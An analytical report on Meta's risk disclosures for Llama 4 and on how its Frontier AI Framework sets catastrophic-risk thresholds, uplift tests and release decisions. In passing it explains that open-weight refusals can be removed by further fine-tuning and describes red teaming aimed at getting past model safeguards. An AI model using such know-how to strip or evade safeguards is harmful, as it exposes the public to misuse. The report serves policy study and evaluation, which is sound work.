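# Risk disclosures for Llama 4 under Meta's Frontier AI Framework

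## The Llama 4 release and the documents published with it

Llama 4 is a family of large language models from Meta. On 5 April 2025 Meta released two of them, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, as open weights, which means anyone who accepts the licence can download the models' parameters (the numbers set during training), run the models on their own machines and train them further. Two months earlier Meta had published its Frontier AI Framework, a policy on when a model would be too dangerous to release because it could help someone cause a catastrophe through a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Meta's disclosures about testing Llama 4 for such dangers fit into two paragraphs of a model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model.

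### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

Scout and Maverick accept text and images and produce text and code. Both have a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters ("experts") and only a few of the blocks process any one token (a word or piece of a word). According to Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Maverick sends each token to one expert that all tokens share and to one of 128 others. Descriptions of these models therefore give two parameter counts, total and active. All the parameters have to be held in memory, but only the active ones are used to process a given token. The figures below for Scout and Maverick come from the model card, Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and those for Behemoth come from the launch post.

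| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Weights released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Weights released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Previewed, still in training |

Behemoth was the strongest of the three. Meta reported that it beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta also used it as a "teacher", training Maverick in part to match its outputs. The company did not release Behemoth in April 2025, and in August 2026 Meta's product page, *Llama 4*, still offered only Scout and Maverick for download.

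Each model name covers more than one version. Meta released a pretrained version, which continues whatever text it receives, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to behave as an assistant. Meta's launch post also gives a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where users vote between models' answers, for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick that the public could not download. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Willison (2025) first attributed this score to the released Maverick, then corrected himself. Interpreting a test result for "Llama 4" therefore requires knowing which version the testers used.

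### Capability tests, refusal tests and open weights

A model card is a document in which the developer describes a model's training, intended use, test results and safeguards. The developer decides how much to include. A single card covers both Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick.

Such documents include two kinds of safety test that are easily confused. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something that would help a person cause serious harm. Testers might give it a program with a security flaw and see whether it produces a working attack, or ask it to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure and compare its answer with an expert's. They want the model to cooperate because they are looking for the limit of what it can do, so a careful tester will give it tools, allow it many attempts and perhaps use a version that does not refuse requests. A refusal test measures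 how often the model declines harmful requests.

A model can get very different results on tests of refusal and tests of capability. It may be able to write attack code but decline every request for it, or answer every request but know too little to help anyone.

Refusals help protect a model that stays on its developer's servers. Meta also put Llama 4 into its own assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram on release day, and there it can add a filter, retrain the model or close an account when something goes wrong. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Refusals come from fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of requests and suitable answers, and a person who holds the weights can run another round with examples in which the model complies. The pretrained versions don't need this extra round, because they haven't been through the stage at which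 Meta trains its assistants to refuse. Filtering the pretraining data is the safeguard described by Meta that is most likely to keep working after a download, because a model has more trouble with material it never saw, though a user with the right material can train it back in.

The licence does restrict users on paper. Meta grants the right to modify the models and make derivative works, requires compliance with an Acceptable Use Policy, and may end the agreement if a user breaches it, after which the user must delete the files. But this is a legal duty, and Meta has no technical means of enforcing it on a private machine. Nor can Meta recall the model by taking down the download page, since the existing copies would remain. In June 2026 the Hugging Face page for the pretrained Scout counted 15,544 downloads in the preceding month and listed 20 fine-tuned derivatives. (Fine-tuning is an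 ordinary use that Meta encourages, so the number of derivatives is no sign of misuse.)

Hardware limits who can run the models, though not by much for Scout. Meta says a compressed Scout can run on a single NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, while Maverick needs a server with several. Willison cited a user who had run Scout on a desktop Mac and said the most compressed version needs 64 gigabytes of memory.

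Refusals still stop casual users, and they matter to every business that builds a product on the model without retraining it. For the catastrophic harms in Meta's framework, though, the concern is determined attackers, and a refusal rate is weak evidence of what they could get out of the weights. A capability test is better evidence, but it can understate the danger if the testers use the model exactly as shipped, because an attacker may improve it first.

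### What Meta published

The model card is the main document. Its "Critical Risks" section has one paragraph on chemical and biological testing and one on cyber testing.

The launch post devotes much more space to training methods and performance than to safety. On safety, Meta says it aims to mitigate "the most severe risks" and describes its red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output. The main novelty is Generative Offensive Agent Testing (GOAT), a program that simulates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation so that human testers can focus on less familiar problems. By this description, GOAT measures whether an attacker can get around the model's safeguards through conversation, so it is closer to a refusal test than a capability test. The post also lists CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity evaluations, as a tool for other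 developers, but it reports no Llama 4 score on it and no other cyber, chemical or biological results. It does report refusal rates on debated political and social topics, where Llama 4 declined fewer than 2% of prompts, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3.

The remaining documents mostly address the people who would use the models:

- The Llama 4 Community License took effect on release day. It contains no test results. Meta supplies the models "as is", and users assume the risks of using them.
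- The Acceptable Use Policy, which the licence incorporates, sets out prohibited uses.
- The *Developer Use Guide: AI Protections* gives advice on building safe products. Meta writes in the card that it followed the guide's best practices in developing Llama 4.
- The protection tools are separate pieces of software. Llama Guard checks what goes into and comes out of a model, Prompt Guard looks for attempts to manipulate it, and Code Shield is a further safeguard that Meta recommends where relevant. A developer has to add them, and a person running the weights privately can leave them off.
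- The technical documentation, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, covers specifications and the format of prompts. It has nothing on chemical, biological or cyber testing.

Meta also published a long research paper for Llama 3, but it seems not to have published an equivalent for Llama 4. OSAI Index's *Llama 4*, a September 2025 entry in an openness index supported by the Dutch Research Council, reports that no preprint or peer-reviewed paper was found. In June 2026, the only paper linked from Scout's Hugging Face page was a 2022 article on the carbon footprint of machine learning, which Meta cites for its emissions estimate.

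*The Llama 4 Herd*, published in January 2026, is an independent synthesis of public materials, according to a note on its first page. It could be mistaken for an official Meta publication because it looks like a technical report and its title is almost identical to that of Meta's launch post. It copies its benchmark tables from the model card and draws on Meta's release materials for its account of safety work, so it is useful as a summary but can't serve as a second source for anything Meta claimed.

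### Where the risk paragraphs stand in the card

Most of the card has little to do with dangerous capabilities. It opens with specifications, intended use, instructions for running the model, computing time and greenhouse gas emissions, then moves to training data, benchmark scores and compression. "Safeguards" comes after all of these, with only a closing section on limitations behind it. Within "Safeguards" the order is as follows:

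1. An introduction sets out Meta's strategy, in which Meta aligns the model for "a standard set of risks" and developers then tailor safety to their own products.
2. "Model level fine tuning" covers training data for safety, refusals, tone and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). On refusals, Meta stresses its effort to make the model decline fewer harmless requests.
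3. "Llama 4 system protections" recommends the separate filters.
4. "Evaluations" covers tests for common uses, tests of particular capabilities, and red teaming.
5. "Critical Risks" has three numbered paragraphs: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials; child safety; and cyber attack enablement.
6. "Community" covers industry groups, grants and channels for reporting problems.

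Two details under "Evaluations", which comes before "Critical Risks", could mislead a reader. Meta uses the term "capability evaluations" there for tests of weaknesses that come with features such as long documents, multiple languages or coding, not for dangerous-capability tests in the sense explained above. For the common-use tests, Meta evaluated "systems composed of Llama models and Llama Guard 3", so it tested the model with a filter. That is a sensible way to test a business chatbot, but it has little bearing on someone who runs the model without the filter. The card has no scores from either group of tests, although it gives benchmark results to a tenth of a point and training emissions as 1,999 tons.

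### Versions of the card

Meta keeps the model card on GitHub and Hugging Face, and other companies that host the models have their own copies. Developers can edit these pages without notice, so it matters whether the 2026 text matches the text published on release day.

The GitHub and Hugging Face versions of Meta's model card agree on training data and computing time. *Meta Transparency Report*, in which the Stanford research centre CRFM scores Meta's disclosures, quotes several sentences from the GitHub card, and the same sentences appear on Hugging Face. That agreement doesn't extend to the risk paragraphs, where there is reason to suspect an edit. As of June 2026, the cyber paragraph on Hugging Face reports that Meta ran cyber tests and ends with a sentence giving its overall finding. That sentence is missing from the otherwise identical paragraph in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*,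 the chip maker's adapted copy of the card, marked as updated on 16 July 2025.

Meta may have added the sentence after NVIDIA copied the card, or NVIDIA may have dropped it while adapting the text. NVIDIA also hosts the instruction-tuned Scout, while the Hugging Face text quoted here is for the pretrained version, and Meta's cards for the two may have differed. A small difference in the table for the instruction-tuned models suggests that NVIDIA used a different source text rather than dropping the sentence by accident. NVIDIA's copy lists the MMLU Pro metric as exact match, the Hugging Face card lists it as accuracy, and a hosting company has no obvious reason to change the label.

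The system prompt that Meta suggests to developers is a second possible sign that the card was edited. On release day Willison quoted the prompt, from what he called the model card, with an instruction not to refuse "political prompts". The Hugging Face card now has "prompts about political and social issues". But Willison may have been quoting Meta's technical documentation, which also has the shorter wording and whose title begins with "Model Cards". The evidence doesn't show when the cyber finding first appeared in the card, so it is safer to attribute it to the card as it stood in June 2026 than to assume that readers had it on 5 April 2025.

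## How the Frontier AI Framework assigns a risk level

Version 1.1 of the Frontier AI Framework, dated 3 February 2025, was in force when Meta released Llama 4. Under it, Meta assigns a model one of three risk levels (critical, high or moderate) according to how much the model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack (Meta, 2025). Meta had promised such a policy when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at the time of the Seoul AI summit. The framework covers Meta's "forthcoming most advanced models", which may or may not include Llama 4.

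The policy is slightly at odds with the rest of Meta's position at the time. In the announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta wrote, "Open sourcing AI is not optional", but the framework sets out the conditions under which Meta would withhold a model.

### Outcomes, scenarios and capabilities

Meta starts with the harms it wants to prevent, which it calls catastrophic outcomes. For each outcome, it describes one or more threat scenarios, or ways a given kind of actor could use a model to complete an essential step toward that outcome. It then identifies each scenario's enabling capabilities, which are what a model must be able to do for the scenario to work.

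An outcome has to meet all four of these criteria to get onto Meta's list:

- **Plausible.** Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and define at least one scenario on that path that testers can simulate.
- **Catastrophic.** The effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new.** Nobody can bring about the outcome as described, at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost, with existing tools and resources.
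- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the effects at once, or no feasible remedy would exist.

Because of the words "as described", whether an outcome is "net new" can depend on who carries it out. A small group of amateurs making a weapon can be a net new outcome even if a government laboratory can already make the same weapon.

Six outcomes met the criteria in version 1.1, with eight scenarios between them. CB stands for chemical and biological.

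| Outcome | Threat scenario | Example enabling capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice | A model automates a whole attack, such as extortion or the theft of a company's key intellectual property, for much less than black-market services cost and/or in a short time | Solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional |
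| Cyber 2: automated discovery and use of critical flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and fix them | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more on average, again cheaply and/or quickly | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in real, complex code |
| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage through long-running scams at scale | A model automates a scam from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than black-market services cost | Planning many steps ahead and using websites and tools unaided |
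| CB 1: spread of known medium-impact weapons to actors of low or moderate skill | Small groups gain enough scientific and practical ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Graduate-level science, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, explaining technical material to non-experts |
| CB 1, second scenario | Small groups consistently carry out complex biological laboratory procedures | Reproducing full laboratory protocols, interpreting images and datasets |
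| CB 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled actors | A well-resourced group obtains a high-impact agent and scales up production | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty |
| CB 2, second scenario | A well-resourced group improves a medium-impact agent until it matches a high-impact one | PhD-level proficiency, use of biological design software |
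| CB 3: high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities, developed by highly skilled actors | A group with extensive resources meaningfully speeds up work on a new agent | PhD-level proficiency, use of biological design software |

Unlike the chemical and biological scenarios, the cyber scenarios do not specify the attacker's skill, although Meta writes in its introduction that its scenarios distinguish between high-skill and low-skill actors. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, find this kind of vagueness across industry frameworks. They warn that developers who do not specify the attacker may underestimate the risk, because their tests may not account for what an expert could do with the model.

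The capabilities in the table are examples. Meta withholds the full list, along with the detailed steps of each scenario, while it works out how to balance transparency against security. The security concern is fair, particularly for biology, but withholding the list prevents outsiders from repeating Meta's first round of tests, because they don't know everything Meta is looking for.

### The sequence of tests

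The process runs from planning through to release roughly as follows.

1. Meta picks a reference class, the comparable models against which it will track the new one. It compares expected capabilities, intended uses and computing needs with those of its own and other developers' models. If it expects the new model to go well beyond the frontier, it runs a threat-modelling exercise in advance.
2. Testers examine a first checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, for the enabling capabilities. Meta calls this an "absence validation test" because it is meant to confirm that the model is not good enough at them to make a scenario possible.
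3. If the model falls short, training continues and Meta keeps watching. If the model performs well enough, testers investigate whether it would enable the scenario itself. These deeper tests may include an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with a control group that has only existing resources.
4. Meta assigns a risk level and applies mitigations. It typically repeats the tests as training nears its end.
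5. Staff assess the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after mitigation. A leadership team then asks for more testing, demands further mitigation or approves the release.

Meta has no fixed set of tests for these stages. It says that it would typically look at cyber risk once a model is good enough at coding, and that it brings in red teams for both domains once a model reaches "certain levels of performance", which it does not specify.

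The absence test matters most for models that pass it, since they may never go through an uplift study. Meta reasons that a scenario needs all of its enabling capabilities, so a model that lacks one can't carry it out. Because the scenario is an essential part of the path to the catastrophe, Meta concludes that the model can't cause the catastrophe either.

This argument has several weak points. An attacker might make up for the missing capability with a skilled accomplice or other software. Meta's list of scenarios may omit a route to the same outcome. Testers may also fail to uncover everything the model can do.

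Meta partly addresses the last of these. It sets up the test version of the model with the kinds of tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model run programs and work through many steps) that a particular attacker might use. It may also consider the attacker's money and access to laboratories or restricted materials. It promises generally to assess how a model's capabilities "might be enhanced", but does not mention further training by the attacker, which is an obvious way to enhance a model whose weights anyone can download.

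In the week the framework came out, the Center for AI Policy criticized the requirement that every capability be present. It argued in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that a model could help with one important step of an attack and still fall below the threshold for some mitigations. This is partly right. A model can be rated high for significant uplift on key tasks without having every capability, and Meta can order deeper tests based on how a model compares with its reference class. But Meta says only that those tests "may include" uplift studies, so it isn't obliged to run the study that would reveal the help.

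### The three levels

| Risk level | Effect of the model | What Meta does | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned form of deployment | Stops development | A small number of experts |
| High | It gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable any scenario | Does not release it, and works to reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
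| Moderate | It gives no significant uplift towards a scenario | Releases it, with mitigations that depend on the test results and release plan | Depends on the release plan |

"Stop development" means something closer to a conditional pause. Meta first tries to reduce the risk to moderate. It also runs a threat-modelling exercise to check whether any other barrier remains between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and reassesses the model, which can then drop to high risk. If it finds none, it does not develop the model further until it has adequate mitigations.

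This procedure makes some sense, because carrying out one part of an attack is not the same as causing a catastrophe. But it means that Meta may move the top threshold when a model crosses it.

Meta is also inconsistent about whether the definition of critical risk accounts for mitigation. In one passage, a model is critical if it would uniquely enable a scenario. The table of thresholds adds the condition that Meta can't mitigate the risk. Under the table's definition, a model that can carry out a scenario in the laboratory could still be rated moderate once Meta has added safeguards. Readers would therefore learn little from a published risk level about what the model could do without those safeguards.

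Meta's examples of mitigations are fine-tuning, misuse filters and response protocols, sanctions screening and geogating (blocking access by location), and staged release. Fine-tuning and filters lose most of their effect once the weights are public, and screening by country only controls the original download. Staged release still gives defenders time to prepare. Since Meta says its evaluations account for how it plans to deploy a model, the same model could reasonably be rated moderate risk if it runs only on Meta's servers and high risk if its weights can be downloaded.

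In one footnote, Meta writes that the science of evaluation can't yet provide definitive numbers for uplift. Experts judge whether uplift is "significant", with third parties involved "where appropriate", and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment. In another footnote, Meta says it can't set fixed numbers for "sufficient performance" on the enabling capabilities either, and relies on expert deliberation. Meta therefore uses judgement to decide both whether a model needs deeper testing and whether its uplift is large enough to block release.

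Below the critical level, Meta also weighs benefits when deciding how to develop and release a model, and it admits that benefits are hard to quantify too. The framework does not make clear whether expected benefits can affect what Meta counts as "significant" uplift.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented because Meta provides none. Suppose a threat scenario depends on a difficult technical task, and 20% of a control group can finish it with existing resources. The share rises to 25% among people using Model A and 60% among people using Model B. The last two rows of the table are for the case where the scenario requires four such tasks in sequence, each with the same success rate and independent of the others.

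| | Control group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finish one task | 20% | 25% | 60% |
| Gain over the control group | | 5 points | 40 points |
| People who finish all four tasks | 0.16% | 0.39% | 13% |
| Multiple of the control group's rate | | 2.4 | 81 |

Model A would probably be rated moderate. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 12 percentage points either way, so a gain of five points could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true gain of that size with 80% reliability would take about 1,100 people per group, so a small study could miss a modest effect that adds up over several steps.

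Model B's gain is far too large to be chance, and most people would call it significant. That would make the model high risk, and Meta would not release it. But the framework sets no threshold between a 15-point gain and a 40-point gain.

The size of the gain also depends on whether staff look at the task or the whole scenario. If Model B helps with only one of the four tasks, success on the full sequence rises from 0.16% to 0.48%. One reviewer could correctly report a 40-point gain on that task, and another a gain of about a third of a point on the full sequence. The framework refers to "key capabilities or tasks", which suggests looking at the task but is not conclusive.

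If Model C can carry out the whole scenario, Meta asks whether the scenario would happen without the model, which is a much stricter test than how much the model helps. On a literal reading, if even a few people could already complete the scenario, a model that raised their success rate to 95% would not uniquely enable it. The "net new" criterion is supposed to deal with this by limiting the list to outcomes that nobody can yet achieve in the form described. Model C is critical if it is the first thing to make such a scenario possible and Meta can't mitigate the risk.

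### Two equally capable models

Meta's glossary defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". A model meets the critical threshold if a specified threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

Suppose another developer has already released Model D, which can do everything Model C can. An attacker could use either model to carry out the scenario, so neither is unique, even though the scenario would be impossible if both disappeared. The "but for" test of causation in law has the same problem. If two people separately start fires, and either fire alone would have burned down the house, the test clears them both.

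It is then unclear which risk level Model C should receive. It isn't critical because it isn't unique, and it isn't high because a high-risk model must not enable any scenario, uniquely or otherwise. The remaining level, moderate, requires that the model give no significant uplift. Meta includes "existing AI models" among the resources available to the control group in an uplift study. If that group can use Model D, it will do about as well as the group with Model C, and the measured uplift will be close to zero. Read literally, the framework would therefore let Meta release a model that can carry out an entire threat scenario.

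Meta's staff might reject that reading, and the footnotes allow them to. But the case also shows a mistake in the framework's reasoning. Meta writes that if its model does not uniquely enable a scenario, the model "cannot be used to realize the catastrophic outcome", because an essential part of the path remains a barrier. With two equal models, either one will get an attacker past that barrier.

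When Meta published the framework, the Center for AI Policy asked about this case and also whether a model would be unique if a small group of human experts could design the same weapon. The scenarios partly answer the second question. CB 1 concerns people of low or moderate skill, so experts' ability to design the weapon unaided should not count against finding the model unique. In CB 2 and CB 3 the attackers are themselves highly skilled, so that ability matters more.

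The case for judging a model against what already exists is strongest when attackers can get both models equally easily. If Model D is a free download, withholding Model C may protect nobody, and Meta would lose the benefits of release. If Model D is available only through a monitored service with filters, an attacker may be unable to get the dangerous help from it, and releasing Model C's weights would make a large difference. Model D's developer can also tighten its safeguards later, an option Meta gives up once it releases Model C's weights. The phrase "existing AI models" does not distinguish between a downloadable model and one available only through a monitored service.

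The baseline also changes with every release. Model B raised success from 20% to 60% in one step. Five successive models could produce the same 40-point rise by adding eight points each, but if each study gave its control group the previous model, no study would find more than an eight-point gain. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models with older ones, rather than with people working without AI, can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

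The "net new" criterion has a similar weakness. Meta says it might remove an outcome that no longer meets its criteria, and an outcome is no longer net new once another developer's model makes it achievable.

### Why Meta uses outcomes, and what it gives up

Meta starts from outcomes when it sets its thresholds, whereas most other developers set theirs by capability. It gives several reasons for this choice. Capabilities will change as the technology develops, but the outcomes people want to prevent tend to stay the same. The same capability can also be used for good or harm, so a threshold based on capability alone could hold back models that pose no catastrophic danger. A short list of outcomes also lets Meta concentrate on the most urgent risks.

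*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports part of this case because it credits outcome-based thresholds with linking models to ultimate harms. It also reports that capability thresholds have become the most common kind for biosafety. They measure risk less directly than thresholds set on risk itself, but they are easier to test. In practice Meta also relies on capabilities, because its first round of tests looks for them. Meta uses the outcomes to identify which capabilities to look for, but still faces the difficulty of deciding what level of capability is too high.

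Critics also think the threshold is too high. Jackson and colleagues use Cyber 1 as an example of a low-probability, high-impact event that could draw attention away from ordinary attack techniques, where AI may make steadier gains. Meta could reply that the framework covers only catastrophic risks and that the company assesses other risks elsewhere. The gap between ordinary attacks and Cyber 1 has narrowed since the framework was written. Jackson and colleagues describe an espionage campaign, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, where AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations against targets including government agencies and technology companies.

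Their criticism of how developers measure risk is harder to answer. Words such as "significant" have no clear boundary, and a yes-or-no threshold can't express how likely a harm is. They propose breaking scenarios into parts, estimating a probability for each part and updating the estimates as evidence comes in. The four-task calculation above is a very simple version of this, and it shows how much such estimates depend on assumptions about how the parts combine.

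A company can choose a number for dangerous uplift even though, as Meta correctly says, none is scientifically established. Jackson and colleagues note that Magic, an AI coding company, set a threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped that figure, for reasons Jackson and colleagues could not establish. Meta itself uses a number in Cyber 2, which counts only flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. A chosen number may be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders can at least see when a company changes it.

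### How the framework compares with others

The most detailed published assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Meta's framework came fourth.

| Area | Meta | Median company | Highest score |
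|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 21% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Identifying risks | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |

Meta did best on risk modelling, a part of risk identification, where its 41% was the highest score of any company. Stelling and colleagues credited Meta with using threat modelling to develop its scenarios and publishing one for every outcome. Most companies publish nothing comparable. Like every other company, though, Meta gives no probability or severity scores for its scenarios.

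The researchers also gave Meta 75% for describing the outcomes it will not tolerate, the highest score on that criterion. Meta scored 50% for its commitment to stop development when mitigation fails, tied with three other companies for the highest score. On that criterion, the researchers noted that "uniquely enable" measures risk relative to existing capabilities rather than by the absolute harm a model could do. Meta got only 10% for defining how good its safeguards must be, because it promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate". The researchers also list more clearly quantified thresholds among Meta's strengths relative to other companies, which is hard to reconcile with the footnotes, where Meta says it can't give fixed numbers for either of its main judgements.

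These scores reward written commitments, whether or not the company follows them. They also don't measure whether a threshold is in the right place, so a company can do well with a clearly described threshold that is far too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta just 5%. (SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the company that finished one place above Meta.)

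Both Stelling et al. and the Center for AI Policy criticise Meta for leaving out harms that an AI system might cause without a malicious user. Meta has since addressed this gap by adding loss of control as a third risk area in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

Meta scored lowest on governance, with no marks for internal audit or board committee oversight and 10% for external audit. Weak oversight is a particular problem for this framework because the senior staff who decide whether a model's uplift is significant work for the company that wants to release it, and the framework does not require anyone outside Meta to check their decision.

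## What the model card says about cyber, chemical and biological testing

Under the framework, Meta's own staff judge the risk, so outsiders depend on the evidence Meta publishes. For Llama 4, that evidence is five sentences in the model card on cyberattacks and two on chemical and biological weapons. Meta describes its method in both paragraphs but reports a finding only for cyberattacks.

### The cyber paragraph

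Meta says its tests aimed to find out whether Llama 4 is "sufficiently capable to enable catastrophic threat scenario outcomes". This phrase combines two terms that the framework keeps separate, the threat scenario and the catastrophic outcome it could lead to. Meta doesn't mention the framework here, but the wording almost certainly comes from it. "Sufficiently capable" is also close to "sufficient performance", the standard in the framework's absence test, so Meta may never have gone on to an uplift study.

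Meta then describes "threat modeling exercises", in which staff work out how an attacker might use the model and what capabilities it would need. The company looked for capabilities that could "automate operations or enhance human capabilities", and it considered both skill and speed. Testers can measure automation by giving the model a target and watching what it does, but they need an uplift study to measure enhancement.

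All three cyber outcomes in the framework involve automation, so Meta seems to have looked more widely than the framework requires. But the tests listed in the model card appear to measure what the model can do by itself, and the card mentions no human participants.

Meta "identified and developed challenges" for the tests, which suggests that it used some existing challenges and created others. A challenge in this field is often a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the participant has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a piece of text that the tester has hidden there. Outsiders can use public challenges to compare models, but the solutions may be in a model's training data. Keeping challenges private avoids that problem but prevents anyone outside the company from repeating the tests. Meta doesn't say how many challenges of each kind it used. It also doesn't mention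 CyberSecEval, its own public test suite, although it wrote in the framework that it had designed the suite to evaluate cyber risk.

Meta ran the challenges on "Llama 4 and peer models" without naming the peers or giving any model's score. This is a serious omission because readers can't tell whether Llama 4 failed the challenges or passed some of them no more often than models that people could already use. In the second case, all of the models could still be dangerous.

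Meta lists three areas that it focused on, and they line up fairly well with the framework's three cyber outcomes.

| Wording in the card | Closest outcome | Example capability in the framework | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "automate cyberattacks" | Cyber 1: compromise of a well-protected company network | Completing complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional's level | Close |
| "identify and exploit security vulnerabilities" | Cyber 2: discovery and use of critical flaws in popular software | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in real, complex code | Close |
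| "automate harmful workflows" | Cyber 3: long-running scams at scale | Planning and carrying out long tasks with websites and other tools | Looser, since Meta doesn't mention fraud |

The matching is an inference, though the order of the list supports it. The card omits the conditions that make the framework's outcomes demanding, such as Cyber 1's fully patched network with multi-factor authentication. A model might "identify and exploit security vulnerabilities" in a hundred-line practice program and still be far from Cyber 2.

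Readers don't know whether Meta used very hard tasks or easier stand-ins. Easier tasks would have been a reasonable choice, because a model that fails an easy task under good testing conditions will very probably fail the hard version too. If Meta used only very hard tasks, a score of zero would show that Llama 4 had not reached the catastrophic level, but not how far below it the model was.

Meta then gives its finding, that Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". "Plausibly" makes this a fairly strong claim, since Meta is ruling out more than likely catastrophes. Other words make it weaker or harder to interpret. The sentence begins with "Overall", so it may average over a good performance in one of the three areas. "Introduce" could mean that Llama 4 poses no such risk, or that it adds none to what other models already pose. And because the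 claim covers only catastrophic outcomes, it leaves open how useful the models might be for ordinary cybercrime. (Whether the finding places Llama 4 at one of the framework's risk levels is a separate question.)

NVIDIA's copy of the card from July 2025 lacks this sentence. Stanford CRFM quoted it from Meta's GitHub card in an index published in December 2025, so it was public by then. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a July comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, quoted the list of three areas and noted that the card had no further details, but didn't mention a finding. This is consistent with Meta having added the sentence later, though a reviewer looking for numbers might have passed over it.

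### The chemical and biological paragraph

Meta devotes one sentence to Llama 4's chemical and biological capabilities. It used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess risks from the "proliferation of chemical and biological weapons". An expert-designed evaluation could be a multiple-choice quiz, a set of open questions about failed experiments, or a trial in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with and without the model, and "other targeted evaluations" could include almost any test. These kinds of test provide very different evidence, because a model can know a lot of textbook biology and still be little help in the laboratory.

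The testing was meant to assess whether Llama 4 "could meaningfully increase the capabilities of malicious actors" to plan or carry out an attack. Measuring this increase, or uplift, requires a baseline, but Meta doesn't describe one. It also doesn't describe the malicious actors, although the framework has separate outcomes for people of low or moderate skill and for well-resourced specialists. A clear explanation of graduate-level biology could help less skilled people a lot but give specialists nothing new.

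The model card's use of the word "proliferation" may also mean that Meta did not test for CB 3. The framework uses the word to describe CB 1 and CB 2, where known kinds of weapon spread to more people, but CB 3 is about developing weapons with new capabilities. A single word is weak evidence, and Meta may have used it loosely, but nothing else in the card indicates that Meta tested for CB 3.

Meta says in the model card that it investigated whether Llama 4 would help someone attack with chemical or biological weapons, but it doesn't say what it concluded. It moves on to red teaming, and the paragraph ends there. Security might justify withholding the test questions, particularly in biology, but it is a poor reason to withhold the conclusion, since a statement that the model gave no meaningful help would be of no use to an attacker.

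Meta calls the section "CBRNE", for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, but its sentence about capability covers only chemical and biological weapons. The red teaming was for "this risk area", which could include all five. Meta may therefore have checked whether the model breaks content rules on radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, but it describes no test of what the model could help someone do with them.

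That is consistent with the framework, which has no outcomes for those three kinds of material. But the gap is avoidable. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind reported that specialists in the biological, radiological and nuclear fields assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Red teaming for policy violations

The rest of the paragraph is about "additional red teaming and evaluations for violations of our content policies". These tests count how often the model gives a forbidden answer, so a low count means the model is good at refusing. That gives little reassurance about a model with open weights, because users can remove the refusals.

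Suppose testers ask a model 100 dangerous questions and record two violations because it refuses the other 98. A user then retrains the model to comply, and it answers all 100. The danger depends largely on how many of those answers are correct, but testers can't learn much about that from the original test because the model refused to answer nearly all the questions.

Even when a model answers, the number of policy violations is a crude measure of danger. It can overstate the danger, because a recipe that would never work can still violate a content policy. It can also understate the danger, because a patient attacker could learn a good deal from many correct answers to innocent-sounding questions about growing cells, none of which violate the policy.

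Red teaming can provide better evidence if a specialist gets past the model's refusals and then grades the accuracy of its answers. Meta's general description of its red teaming could cover this, since the goals include "extracting harmful information". But the team Meta describes consists of experts in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning and integrity (the policing of abuse on Meta's platforms), along with multilingual content specialists. Meta lists no chemists or biologists on the team, though some may be among the "subject-matter experts in critical risk areas" it consults when setting the team's goals. Meta uses the findings to improve its benchmarks and safety training data.

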